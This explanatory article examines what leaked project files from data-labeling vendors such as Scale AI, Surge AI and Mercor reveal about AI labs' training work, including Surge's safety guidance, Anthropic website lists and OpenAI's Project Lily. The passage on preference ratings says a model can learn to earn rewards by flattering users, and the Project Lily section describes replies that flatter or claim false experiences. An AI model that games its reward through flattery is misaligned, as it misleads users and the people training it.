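# What leaks from data-labeling vendors reveal about AI training projects

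## What data-labeling vendors do and what their project files contain

A data-labeling vendor recruits people to write, rate or check training data for AI laboratories and technology companies. These clients pay for the data, and contractors do the work, by the task or by the hour. A project's files include an instruction guide, lists of prompts, spreadsheets, and messages to a few hundred or a few thousand contractors. These files describe what a client is teaching its models, and the laboratories themselves disclose little about this.

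A vendor leak is any disclosure of project files that the vendor did not intend. In 2025, Scale AI and Surge AI, two of the largest vendors, left project files open to anyone who had the links. Contractors have shown other files to reporters. According to Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, a hacking group claimed in March 2026 to have stolen four terabytes of data from a third vendor, Mercor. What an outsider can learn from a leak depends on what the files contain, which in turn depends on how the work is done.

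Data labeling is older than chatbots. *Feeding the machine*, a feature The Verge published in late 2025, traces it to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where thousands of people labeled images of dogs and cats for pennies, and then to Scale AI's Remotasks platform, where workers drew boxes around stop signs and traffic cones for makers of self-driving cars. After ChatGPT came out, AI labs needed people who could judge prose, then code, then medical advice. They had also used up the training data that was easy to get. There are no good statistics on what the labs now spend, but investors and industry insiders roughly estimate more than $10 billion in 2025, most of it from about five companies.

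### One project, from request to delivery

*你可能會是下個目標* (Dzieza, 2026), a feature for The Verge that another site reposted under this Chinese title, draws on interviews with more than 30 contractors. In the usual pattern it describes, a laboratory discovers that its model is weak on a subject such as chemistry, so it pays a vendor to find chemists. Mindrift, another vendor, says most of its projects also begin with a client that wants its model to be more accurate, better aligned or more reliable. Mindrift's staff then work out with the client what kind of data would improve it. The request therefore already records where a laboratory's model falls short, which the laboratory would rather keep private.

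The vendor then hides the client's identity by giving the project a codename, and managers refer to the customer only as "the client". Contractors who find out the name may not share it, even with colleagues, and one Mercor agreement lets them describe their work only in the vaguest terms. Some are so afraid of losing the job that they avoid even the codename in public. On public forums, people working on a project codenamed Raven called it Poe.

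Next, the vendor writes the instruction guide, the closest thing the project has to a specification. The guide defines the task, describes a good submission and explains how to handle edge cases. For the chemistry project, it would have to specify which branch of chemistry the client wants, how hard the questions should be and what counts as a mistake. At this stage, Mindrift's staff review earlier projects for instructions that confused people and edge cases that people misread. This should make guides more explicit over time, and so more revealing if they leak.

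Contractors join after a screening, which at Mercor meant a video interview with an AI interviewer, a background check and monitoring software on the contractor's own computer. A former freelance journalist whom Dzieza calls Katya then joined a channel on Slack, a workplace chat program, with hundreds of other people. They wrote prompts that someone might give a chatbot, the ideal response to each, and a detailed checklist of what made it ideal. Each task took several hours. Managers never told her whose model it was or what the project was for. Other projects are much larger. One that Mercor ran for Meta had about 5,000 people in its Slack, who tagged whatever appeared in Instagram videos. Instructions for such a project have to reach thousands of people whom the vendor can drop at any moment.

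A second set of contractors checks the work of the first, though software now does a good part of this. CNA's *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand* (2026) reports that Alex Ratner, who runs the vendor Snorkel AI, told Reuters that experts devise the tasks and grading criteria while AI automates much of the quality control. These checks are imperfect. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, which reports a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, found that 87% regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained to do. The sample is small, and a union with an interest in the result helped run the survey. But Dzieza also interviewed a worker who, short of time, had ChatGPT and Copilot rework prompts she was supposed to write unaided. Every vendor forbids this because they sell human expertise. A project file shows what the client ordered,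 but the data it received may have been worse.

Once the chemists finish a batch, the vendor sends it to the AI lab and pauses the job while the lab tests how the data affects the model. The lab may then order more data in a slightly different form or ask for only organic chemists, or it may end the project or take it to another vendor. Katya's project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor announced its cancellation a few days later. Because the order changes from batch to batch, a guide records what one client wanted at one moment, and a long project can leave several conflicting guides.

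### The four main kinds of training data

The simplest product is a prompt paired with a written answer that a good model should give. A chemist might write the question "Why does old aspirin smell of vinegar?" and then explain that moisture breaks the drug down into salicylic acid and acetic acid. Contractors call the finished response a golden output. Some also write out every step that led them to it, in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself. This reasoning trace gives the model a pattern to follow on similar problems.

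A preference rating takes less work. The contractor reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one, such as the explanation of a mortgage that a first-time buyer could follow. ChatGPT got much of its fluency from ratings, through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The laboratory trains a second model to predict which responses people will like, then uses its predictions to reward the chatbot during training. The signal is crude, and a model can learn to earn rewards by flattering users, which is easier than checking facts.

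Laboratories turned to grading rubrics for more detailed feedback on model responses. Models had improved quickly by trial and error in mathematics and code, where it is possible to check whether an answer is right or a program runs. A legal brief can't be checked this way, so a professional writes a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a particular prompt, and the laboratory scores the model's response against it. *Feeding the machine* gives an example from a medical benchmark released by OpenAI, in which a model asked about an unresponsive neighbor earns reward for advising the user to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR, and for meeting 16 other criteria. The whole benchmark has nearly 50,000 criteria. A single rubric can take ten hours or more to refine, and people in the industry say that laboratories order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for one training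 run. At ten hours each, even 10,000 rubrics would take 100,000 hours, or about 50 people working full time for a year.

A reinforcement-learning environment is a simulated workplace or program in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score. Often it is a simplified copy of real software, such as the delivery app DoorDash or the customer-tracking software Salesforce, where the model can click and type without doing any harm. Mercor's chief executive writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that Deeptune, which Mercor acquired that year, had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications where agents can practice. Aakash Sabharwal, an engineering executive at Scale AI, argues that the score should depend on more than the model's last action. To send an email, for example, a model has to open a browser, start a message and type it.

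An environment may also consist mostly of documents. In what Mercor calls world-building, groups of lawyers, bankers or consultants role-play a team in their own profession, with dedicated email accounts and calendars, and write a hundred or more documents for a fictional project, such as a mining company's decision whether to go into data centers. A second team uses the documents to create tasks that a model working inside the fictional company fails, then writes rubrics and golden outputs for them.

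### Conversational and agentic training

Conversational training improves the tone, accuracy or safety of a model's individual answers. For example, in her second project at Mercor, Katya read chats between a chatbot and people who seemed to be practicing English, and rated how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was appropriate. Nieman Lab describes similar work on Scale AI's Outlier platform, where contractors write test prompts and grade the accuracy and grammar of the responses.

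Agentic training teaches a model to complete multi-step tasks using tools, software or a computer. A typical task might be to search a copy of a sales database for every customer whose contract ends this month, draft a renewal letter to each one and log the letters. The model has to choose each action based on the result of the last one, and a wrong click near the start can spoil everything after it.

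Of the four kinds of data, only environments are a clear sign of agentic training. A rubric can apply to a single piece of medical advice or to the spreadsheets a model produces during an hour in a simulated office. A coding project may involve writing one function on request, which is not agentic, or repairing a large program by running it, reading the errors and trying again, which is. World-building is the hardest to classify, because a consultant who drafts minutes for an imaginary mining company appears to be doing ordinary office writing, and her project file may not mention the model that will later work there. Clients also buy old and new kinds of data at once. Edwin Chen, the founder of Surge AI, told The Verge that the newer forms of training almost complement the older ones, so a laboratory with a conversational project at one vendor may well have an agentic project at another.

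### The main vendors and what they know

Mercor's growth has been the most conspicuous. In November 2026 it raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, and Foody put its annualized gross revenue at $3 billion. That is twelve times its sales in the latest month, which NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* (2026) reports as $250 million. According to the research firm Sacra's profile *Mercor*, the company's gross revenue for the first half of 2026 was $614 million, and contractors receive 60 to 70% of what clients pay. Foody says the company's network includes more than five million experts, while Sacra reports that a little over 30,000 are active in a given week.

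In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI, which implied a valuation of $29 billion. That was still the latest confirmed figure in December 2026, according to Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026). Forbes estimates that Surge AI is worth about $24 billion, but that figure does not come from an investment. Handshake AI grew out of a job site for college students. Its gross annualized revenue from AI training passed $150 million in November 2025 and had reached nearly $1 billion by the time of Hornstein and Weinberg's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* (2026). Turing, a former staffing agency that moved into training data after OpenAI approached it in 2022, is the one whose size is hardest to estimate among the five. These figures can't be used to rank the companies because valuations, estimates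 and annualized rates measure different things.

These firms work for competing laboratories because there are so few buyers. About half a dozen AI companies buy such data in bulk, and all of them use several vendors. Foody claims that Mercor has made training data for every frontier lab. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relays The Information's account of a financial document, according to which companies that build foundation models, the large general models behind products such as ChatGPT, supplied about 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the main clients. Scale AI claims on its web page *Reliable AI Systems for Critical Decisions* that 90% of the leading builders of generative models are users. That is marketing, and the company's July 2026 press release more cautiously refers to "many of the major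 frontier labs" (Scale AI, 2026).

The laboratories know that this arrangement exposes information about their work. Amir Efrati of The Information reported that after Google managers learned OpenAI had been using Turing's coders for more than a year, they hurried to ask Turing's chief executive whether Google would need 500, 800 or 1,000 programmers. When Meta bought into Scale AI, rival laboratories pulled back from Scale, although its interim chief executive said in September 2025 that it was still working with Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Vendors see what a laboratory orders but not what it does with the data. A senior employee of one vendor told Dzieza that the clients "want to keep us in the dark", and sometimes a laboratory is itself unsure what data it needs.

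Outsiders have several reasons to want to see those orders. Competitors can learn where to spend, and Kannegieter expects fast followers, especially in China, to go after the data itself. The orders could also help enforce a proposed restriction on AI agents. Some researchers would allow narrow systems, which do one kind of job such as reading X-rays, and non-agentic systems, which answer questions without pursuing goals, but would restrict autonomous general agents, which could carry out long tasks of almost any kind without supervision. In February 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and co-authors argued for a non-agentic design they named Scientist AI, which would explain and predict but take no actions in the world. A restriction on agents would have to cover training as well as products, since a laboratory can train an agent and use it internally for months before releasing anything.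 Whoever enforced the rule would need to know which laboratories were training agents, and vendor orders could help because laboratories order copies of office software with scored tasks inside them well before any product reaches the public.

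## Files left open to anyone with a link: Scale AI and Surge AI in 2025

In June and July 2025, Business Insider and Inc. magazine reported on three sets of project files that Scale AI and Surge AI had left open to anyone with the link. Some concerned work for Google, xAI, Meta and Anthropic. Outsiders can most easily see what a laboratory has ordered when a vendor leaves its files open. Much of what follows about Business Insider's findings comes from other outlets that relayed them.

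### How an open link works

Both vendors used Google Docs, which gives each file a web address containing a long random string of characters. Normally, only the owner and the accounts the owner names can open a new file. The owner can change one setting to let anyone with the address open it, and can choose whether these people can only read the file or also comment on it or edit it. Readers don't have to sign in, and if they don't, the owner can't tell who they are.

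Nobody could realistically guess the random string, so the address works like a password. But people are much less careful with addresses than with passwords. They paste them into chats, bookmark them and still have them after leaving a job. The vendor can't shut out just one former contractor who has kept an address. It has to close the link for everybody and let the current contractors back in some other way.

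Web addresses also end up in search engines. Fortune's *A trove of users' seemingly private conversations with Anthropic's Claude AI chatbot* (2026) gives an example from outside data labeling. Claude users can create a link to a conversation, typically to show it to someone else. In July 2026, members of a Reddit channel about Claude found that a particular search phrase brought up many of these conversations on Google. Some reportedly contained names, home addresses and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets.

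A vendor takes this risk because an open link avoids the work and delays of managing access for a large workforce that changes all the time. If a project had 5,000 contractors, like the one Mercor ran for Meta, and 20 files, naming every reader on every file would take 100,000 permissions, which the vendor would have to update whenever someone joined or left. Giving access to a single group of all the contractors would be much less work, but contractors use their own email accounts, and anyone who signed in with an unlisted account couldn't open the instructions. Contractors paid by the task would lose money until somebody fixed this, and the client's batch would arrive late.

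One open file also tends to lead to others. The instruction guide for a chemistry project might link to a spreadsheet of prompts, a set of model answers, a page of common questions and a list of who is working on what. Contractors need those files too, so the vendor has to open them, and then anyone with the guide can read them. Opening a folder normally opens everything inside it, including files that staff add later. A reporter with one address may therefore be able to read a whole project, and a second project if the staff reused a file from it. But the reporter won't find projects that share no links with the first one, so files found this way aren't a fair sample of a vendor's work.

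If strangers can edit a file, a reader can't be sure that the vendor wrote a given line. But Google Docs keeps a dated history of earlier versions, which people who can edit a file can usually see. A reporter who can see it can check the text and find out how old it is.

### Scale AI's files for Google, xAI and Meta

In June 2025 Business Insider reported that it had read thousands of pages in 85 Google Docs from Scale AI's projects. Ticong (2025) relays the findings in *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, an article for the technology site TechRepublic. Anyone with the links could open the documents, including some labeled "confidential", and edit some of them. Contractors called the system "incredibly janky".

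At least seven of the files were confidential instruction manuals for work on Bard, Google's chatbot. They described problems with Bard, such as its difficulty with complex questions, and showed contractors how to fix them. Google renamed the chatbot Gemini in February 2024, so the manuals probably date from 2023 or very early 2024, well over a year before the public learned of them. Scale had tried to hide the client's identity, but some files still had Google's branding.

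Business Insider had already published a related story on June 13. In *Scale AI documents show Google extensively using ChatGPT*, Rollet (2025) reported on a project known as Bulba, in which Scale's contractors compared Bard's answers with ChatGPT's. Windows Central's *To catch up with ChatGPT, Google reportedly cribbed OpenAI's homework* relays the story and adds that Business Insider had exclusively viewed the documents, which doesn't establish whether it found them through a public link or got them from a contractor.

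What Bulba shows about Google depends on how the contractors used ChatGPT's answers. If they only marked which chatbot did better, Google learned where Bard was behind, a test any company might run against its main rival. If they rewrote Bard's answers with ChatGPT's in view, some of ChatGPT's content could have passed into Bard's training data. The headline of Rollet's article quotes the instruction "Make it BETTER than GPT", which sounds more like rewriting. The difference also matters legally, because OpenAI's terms of use forbid using ChatGPT's output to develop competing models.

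Google had faced a similar accusation in 2023, soon after Bard's release. According to 9to5Google's *Bard reportedly used responses from ChatGPT for training, Google denies*, a report claimed that Google had trained Bard on ChatGPT responses that people had shared online. Google denied this. The Bulba documents show that ChatGPT had some part in the work on Bard, which the denial did not reveal. They don't prove the denial false, because having contractors compare answers differs from collecting shared responses from the web.

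Inc. magazine also reported in June 2025 that unqualified contributors had filled Scale's work for Google with spam. Google may therefore often have received lower-quality work than the manuals specified.

The files described at least ten generative AI projects for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Ticong names only one, Project Xylophone, which had a list of 700 prompts for improving the model's conversation across a wide range of subjects. The number of prompts is a poor measure of the project's size, because many contractors can hold different conversations from the same prompt. The xAI files date from 2023 at the earliest, when the company was founded, and Ticong gives no closer date. She doesn't describe the other projects, so some of them may have involved a different kind of training.

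Meta's files included labeled audio clips, which contractors used to train a chatbot to speak, and documents that set standards for expressiveness. Users would have trouble working out those standards from the finished product, even if they noticed that the chatbot sounded livelier than it did last year. The date of this work is also unclear.

Scale also exposed personal information about thousands of its own contractors. Spreadsheets listed their private Gmail addresses next to labels such as "high quality", "low quality" and "cheating". One file was titled "Good and Bad Folks", and another "move all cheating taskers". Others recorded pay disputes and the names of people Scale had "mistakenly banned". Contractors could be publicly listed as cheats without knowing it. A competitor or criminal could have emailed these people directly, with a good idea of which project they worked on and whether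 they had a grievance against Scale.

Scale replied that it was investigating and had turned off public sharing in the systems it manages. Google, xAI and Meta each either declined to comment or didn't answer, though accounts differ on which did which, so none of them has confirmed that the documents describe its projects. Scale came close to confirming it, since it spoke of protecting confidential information and didn't dispute that the files were real.

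### Surge AI's safety guidelines

A few weeks later, on July 15, Inc.'s *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025) described an 83-page Google Doc titled "Updated Safety Guidance", which Surge had last updated on July 16, 2024. Surge told Inc. that its revenue in the previous year was $1 billion. It recruits contractors through a subsidiary, DataAnnotation.Tech, and the document gave them instructions for marking chatbot responses as unsafe on subjects including medical advice, sexual content, violence and hate speech.

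Many of the rules turn on small differences between two requests about the same subject:

| The chatbot should refuse | The chatbot may answer |
|---|---|
| "How do I break into an office building?" | "How do people break into office buildings?", with a general explanation |
| Instructions for making a 3D gun | How manufacturers make guns, what kinds there are and how they compare |
| An essay about gay people pushing a "gay agenda" | A request for a joke about gay people, if the joke isn't insulting |

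The chatbot may describe in general terms how people commit a crime, but it may not help a user commit one. This rule is hard to apply, because a burglar can ask how "people" break into buildings and a novelist can ask "how do I". Thomas le Bonniec, a doctoral researcher at the Polytechnic Institute of Paris who studies digital labor, told Inc. that the limits of what a chatbot may say are generally a gray zone, and that the judgment they require contradicts the idea that this work is unskilled.

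The rules on other subjects were simpler. Medical advice was never acceptable, and the chatbot was to send the user to a healthcare professional instead. OpenAI's medical benchmark, released in 2025, does nearly the opposite by rewarding a model for giving first-aid advice. So by the time the guidance became public, it poorly described what at least one large laboratory wanted. The rules were becoming more permissive, though. The introduction said that most of the changes let chatbots do more than before, and warned contractors that if they were marking harmless answers as unsafe, they might be misreading the rules.

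Inc. highlights a line that told contractors to mark claims about AI taking over the world as "Unrelated to Safety". Inc. takes this to mean that superintelligent AI, a system smarter than all of humanity, is no cause for concern, and le Bonniec sees "techno-solutionist" thinking in it. That reads too much into the line. The guidance sorts text by whether it could hurt the reader or others, and a chatbot that talks about robots taking over the world does little harm of that kind. Someone very worried about superintelligence could still apply the rule without hesitation. The line also doesn't show whether any laboratory was training systems that could act on their own.

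A Surge spokesperson said the document was several years old and "purely for our internal research". The spokesperson added that the examples were deliberately provocative because Surge's models have to learn what danger looks like, as a doctor has to know illness. Surge took the document offline after Inc. asked about it.

Parts of this explanation are hard to reconcile with the file. Surge updated it a year before Inc. published the story, although a document can be several years old and still be updated. The introduction addresses people who were already rating responses under an earlier version of the rules, so this was a working manual of some kind. But contractors may have been rating responses for Surge's own study, using models that no client had ordered. In that case, the guidance reflects Surge's view of how a safe chatbot should behave rather than any laboratory's policy.

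The client, if there was one, remains unknown. Inc. mentions Google and OpenAI as clients of Surge, and Futurism's summary of the Inc. article uses Anthropic's Claude as its example of a model that Surge's contractors train. Neither article connects the document to any of these companies. There is no evidence that these were the rules for Claude or ChatGPT, though the coverage could easily give that impression.

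### Surge AI's website list for Anthropic

The third set of files was linked to a named client. On July 23, 2025, eight days after the Inc. article, Business Insider reported that Surge had left many documents about its work for Anthropic on Google Drive, open to anyone with the link. beSpacific's *Here's the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic's AI* reproduces a long extract. According to the documents, the work was meant to make Anthropic's AI sound more human, avoid "offensive" statements and cite documents more accurately. The files included a spreadsheet of websites that contractors could use and websites they had to avoid.

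Price (2025), in *Here's the List of Websites Gig Workers Used to Fine-Tune Anthropic's AI*, relays Business Insider's report that the spreadsheet listed more than 120 permitted sites, mainly in academia, healthcare, law and finance. They included ten American universities, the New England Journal of Medicine, Cambridge University Press, the US National Archives and a list of United Nations treaties. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*, which also relays Business Insider, reports more than 50 barred sites, including The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal, Reddit, Stanford University and the academic publisher Wiley. None of the three accounts dates the spreadsheet.

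Business Insider also posted both lists on DocumentCloud, an archive where journalists publish source documents, so readers can check the reporting. The permitted list there is titled "Teaching AI – Example Sites You Can Use". If Surge chose that title, the 120 sites were examples, and contractors could presumably use similar ones.

According to Tom's Guide, contractors could draw on the permitted sites when they wrote prompts and answers for reinforcement learning from human feedback. To improve citations, for example, a contractor might ask the model a question about a New England Journal of Medicine article and prefer the response whose citations supported its claims. An unreliable source would make this harder, which may be one reason to have a list.

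The list concerns fine-tuning, the stage at which a laboratory adjusts an existing model with a relatively small amount of selected data. In the earlier stage, pre-training, the model learns from an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the web. Claude's pre-training data could have included barred sites and left out permitted ones, so the spreadsheet doesn't reveal what Anthropic collected from the web. Tom's Guide reports that experts warn courts may not treat the two stages very differently in copyright cases.

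Tom's Guide, too, favors copyright as the explanation for the barred sites, and mentions that Reddit had recently sued Anthropic over the alleged misuse of its data. But many of the permitted sites also restrict the use of their content. The Mayo Clinic, Cornell University and Morningstar, a financial research company, told Business Insider that they had no agreement with Anthropic to use their data for training. If Surge was trying to avoid legal trouble, it seems to have avoided the owners most likely to object and used others with similar rights. That could explain why The New York Times and Reddit were barred, but it is harder to see why Stanford and Harvard would be on different lists.

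An Anthropic spokesperson told Business Insider that an outside vendor had made the spreadsheet "without our involvement", that Anthropic had been "unaware of its existence until today", and that it couldn't confirm the contents. Surge wouldn't comment on who was responsible for the list. It said it takes data security seriously, restricts documents by project and access level where possible, and was looking into the matter.

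Anthropic's statement is plausible. A client that asks for more accurate citations may well let the vendor choose the sources, and a vendor can quickly write such a list. The statement is also convenient, since it distances Anthropic from a document that could matter in copyright disputes. In the part that Business Insider quoted, the spokesperson disputed only who chose the websites, and didn't deny that Surge worked on Anthropic's models or that the work had the aims described in the other files. If Anthropic is right, a file from a client's project can contain decisions that the client never made or saw, but that the public will still attribute to the client.

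Closing one file does little to protect the others. Surge took down its safety guidance after a call from Inc., whose July 15 story noted that Scale had made a similar mistake earlier in the year. Surge locked the Anthropic documents only after Business Insider asked about them. Business Insider may have asked before the Inc. story appeared, but more probably the Anthropic files stayed open for some days after Surge knew that reporters were finding its documents.

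### Where the agents were

The training that can be identified in these files is conversational. Google's contractors worked on Bard's answers, xAI's on the quality of its model's conversation, and Meta's on how a chatbot sounds when it speaks. Under Surge's guidance, single responses were classified as safe or unsafe, and Surge contractors on the Anthropic project tried to improve tone and citations. Nobody who described these files reported reinforcement-learning environments or other agentic work.

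Surge was probably also doing agentic work while the conversational files were open. Its website lists "Tool Use" and "Behavior Cloning" beside reinforcement learning from human feedback. Tool use means teaching a model to call other programs, such as a search engine, and behavior cloning means training it to copy recorded human actions. Contrary Research's *Surge AI*, a profile written for investors, dates the company's move toward agents to 2024 and reports that Surge began to offer reinforcement-learning environments as a result.

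The age of the files may explain part of this. The Bard manuals come from a time when laboratories were mostly buying conversational data, and the safety guidance dates from 2024 at the latest. The format probably matters too. Instructions for rating an answer fit in a Google Doc, but a copy of a sales program with scored tasks has to run on a server, where an open document link wouldn't expose it. The people who write those tasks still need a guide, though, which could leak like any other.

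Reporters also choose what to write about. General readers can quickly understand a rule about gay jokes or a ban on The New York Times, so these are much more likely to become stories than a manual for checking whether a model has updated a customer record. Business Insider read 85 documents from Scale, and the relayed accounts describe only some of them. Those accounts do not describe at least nine of the xAI projects, any of which could have involved agents.

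## Contractor documents passed to reporters, 2024 to 2026

Between December 2024 and September 2026, news outlets described project files from work for Google, Meta and OpenAI. Someone with access appears to have given or shown most of these files to a reporter, whereas the Scale AI and Surge AI files that reporters read in 2025 were open to anyone with the link. Several of the passed files again concerned conversational training, but those from two OpenAI projects described work that takes a professional hours or days.

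### From a contractor to a reporter

A contractor who passes a document to a reporter chooses to break a confidentiality agreement, whereas an open link is a vendor's mistake. The contractor risks losing the job and, depending on what legal protection applies, being sued. Contractors worry about these risks even when they have no files to share. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a communications expert who trained models for a leading laboratory asked the reporter to withhold her real name because of the confidentiality clauses in her contract.

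The vendor also has a better chance of finding out who leaked a restricted file, because only people on a list can open it, and a quotation from one version of a guide may shorten that list further. In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, an article for the technology site 404 Media, Cox (2026) asked people who review prompts for OpenAI or Anthropic to contact him from a non-work device. Some contractors would find this hard because Mercor has put monitoring software on their own computers.

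The reporter then has to work out whether the file is real. A file behind an open link sits in the vendor's own account, but anyone can fake a copy or a screenshot. It helps if several kinds of material agree. Cox had seen instruction guides, Slack channels, real prompts from ChatGPT users and the system for rating answers, and had spoken to someone who works with the prompts. The client's reply can also settle whether the material is real. OpenAI told him that it filters conversations before they reach contractors, which amounts to admitting that contractors read them.

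Readers see only what the reporter publishes, and the reporter may hold back the best evidence to protect the source. Cox quotes none of the prompts he saw, for that reason. Business Insider, however, posted the Surge website lists it reported on, so anyone could check them. Contractors can pass on only the projects they can see, and are presumably more likely to do so if something about the work seems wrong. The documents reporters receive may therefore overrepresent projects that invade people's privacy or threaten their jobs.

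Outlets often write only that they have "seen" documents, which could mean that they have copies, that a contractor showed them a screen, or that they found an open link. So it isn't always certain that a person passed the files on.

### Google's comparison of Gemini with Claude

In December 2024, TechCrunch reported on internal correspondence about contractors who rated answers from Google's Gemini. According to Techzine, they had up to 30 minutes per prompt to decide whether Gemini or Anthropic's Claude had given the better answer, using criteria such as truthfulness and comprehensiveness. The contractors had recently begun to notice references to Claude in Google's comparison platform, which suggests that nobody had told them which model they were comparing with Gemini.

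According to The Decoder, TechCrunch found that Claude tended to be more safety-conscious than Gemini. iPhone in Canada's *Google Leverages Anthropic's Claude to Enhance Gemini AI Performance* (2024) adds that some of Gemini's answers contained inappropriate content, and mentions concerns about the expertise of the contractors who evaluate Gemini. Limited expertise is a serious problem if truthfulness is one of the criteria, because a rater who can't follow a medical answer may judge it by how confident it sounds.

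In Ammon News' *Google is using Anthropic's Claude to improve its Gemini AI*, Google DeepMind spokesperson Shira McNamara confirmed that Google occasionally compares outputs as part of its evaluations, but said that "any claim that we have used Anthropic models to train Gemini is false". Google wouldn't say whether it had Anthropic's permission. Anthropic, in which Google is an investor, declined to comment before the story appeared.

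McNamara's denial covers less than Anthropic's terms of service, which forbid customers to use Claude to develop or train a competing model without approval, according to iPhone in Canada. For example, if raters kept preferring Claude because it refuses dangerous requests that Gemini answers, Google could pay for new examples in which Gemini refuses. No text written by Claude would enter Gemini's training data, so the denial would be true, but Google would still have used Claude to develop Gemini. The reports don't show what Google did with the results of this comparison or of Project Bulba, the earlier comparison of Bard with ChatGPT.

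### Meta's chatbots that write first

In July 2025, Business Insider reported on guidelines from the vendor Alignerr for a Meta project codenamed Project Omni. The project was to teach chatbots that people create in AI Studio, a no-code Meta tool, to send users follow-up messages unprompted. The messages would go to people on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta is developing chatbots that will send unsolicited messages to users* (2025). Business Insider had read Scale's files through open links only weeks earlier, so it may have found Alignerr's guidelines the same way.

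According to Alignerr training materials reported by The Decoder, a chatbot could message a user first only if the user had sent it at least five messages within 14 days, and it could then send only one follow-up. For example, a cooking chatbot might ask how the dinner went a few days after someone had spent an evening asking it about curries.

A simple program can make a chatbot start conversations by counting messages and determining when to send one. The model only has to write a short, friendly text that refers to an earlier conversation, and contractors who judge such texts are doing conversational training. Alignerr's guidelines revealed more about Meta's motives, which users who got these messages could otherwise only guess. Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages* quotes the guidelines as saying that the project would "help to improve re-engagement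 and user retention".

### Project Lily

In September 2026, Cox reported that OpenAI was paying hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the chatbot's replies, in an effort codenamed Project Lily. IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily* relays that the firm Crossing Hurdles recruits some of the contractors and that Mercor handles their pay.

A contractor picks a task from a dashboard and reads what the user wrote, sometimes a whole conversation. The contractor then summarizes what the user seems to want, rates several ChatGPT replies from one to seven, and critiques them. The summary presumably makes the contractor settle on one interpretation of the request before judging the replies.

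Suppose a user asks ChatGPT for help with a speech for his father's funeral. One reply opens by telling him this is a beautiful idea, another says "I know what that's like", and a third offers a short draft and asks what his father was like. The third should get the best score under the guidelines. The first flatters the user, which OpenAI wants less of, and the second claims an experience that ChatGPT can't have had. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* explains that ChatGPT may say it found some information, but not that it likes to do something "as a chef". Contractors also mark replies down for emojis, a patronizing tone and "AI-speak".

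The files cover only part of OpenAI's conversational training. Tom's Hardware notes that the contractors don't grade factual accuracy, apart from flagging obvious mistakes, and infers that at least one other team does. Read alone, the Project Lily guides could therefore make OpenAI seem to care more about emojis than about accuracy. The files also don't identify the model that OpenAI is training, according to The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*.

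One contractor told Cox that the job paid more than $50 an hour and was "very rote", and that the guidelines kept changing and sometimes contradicted each other.

Most of the coverage concerned privacy. Contractors don't see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of the user's earlier conversations, shown above the prompt, which can include where the person lives. Some users had asked ChatGPT not to share what they wrote. OpenAI said that a model called Privacy Filter removes personal information first, though the company warns on its own web page that the model can miss uncommon identifiers. Contractors on other projects have described the same problem. In August 2025, Fortune (2025) relayed Business Insider's interviews with four people who had worked on Meta's chatbots through Alignerr and Scale's Outlier platform. They said that users shared their names, phone numbers and email addresses,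 and that unredacted personal data was more common on Meta's projects than on similar work for other clients. They could make that comparison because they had worked for several clients, whereas the guide to a single project wouldn't have allowed it.

Cox asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. OpenAI didn't answer, but after he published the story it pointed to a help page that says humans may review content to "improve model performance". Tom's Hardware found that this notice was at least two years old. So OpenAI had already disclosed human review, but in a place few users would look. Cox's documents also showed how many people are involved, what they see and what they teach the model. The setting that allows OpenAI to use chats for training is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans and off for business and education customers. Switching it off doesn't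 withdraw earlier conversations.

The law may determine whether a help page is enough. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) cites a September 2025 ruling by the European Union's Court of Justice that a company's duty to inform people applies before it transfers their data, whether or not the recipient could identify them. On that view, OpenAI would still have to tell users even if it removed their usernames. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review, but only for Claude users who have switched on a setting that permits it.

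Cox had invited more contractors to write to him, which may have helped him report his next story. Eight days later, Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that several contractors had lost their jobs because they used AI to do the work. According to internal documents cited in Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026), agencies that manage more than 10,000 contractors audit them for such shortcuts. Project Lily involves only hundreds of people, so most of these contractors probably work on other OpenAI projects. Since some contractors used AI, it may also have made some of the judgments about whether ChatGPT sounded too much like an AI.

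### Project Mercury

Before Cox described Project Lily, reporters had found OpenAI paying for much longer pieces of work. In October 2025, Bloomberg reported that more than 100 former investment bankers were helping to train OpenAI's models under the codename Project Mercury. The bankers were teaching them to build financial models, the spreadsheets bankers use to estimate how a deal would affect a company's finances. *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers’ workload* (El Chmouri, 2025) drew on documents Bloomberg had seen and on one unnamed person who knew about the project.

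A chatbot interviewed the applicants for about 20 minutes, and they then took a test on financial statements and another on building a financial model. Those who got in earned $150 an hour. They wrote a prompt in simple terms, for example about a company going public or restructuring its debts, and then built the spreadsheet that a good analyst would produce in response. OpenAI expected them to work in Excel and follow the industry's conventions, down to margin sizes and italics for percentages. Contractors made a reviewer's corrections before their work went into OpenAI's systems. Each contractor was expected to submit one model a week.

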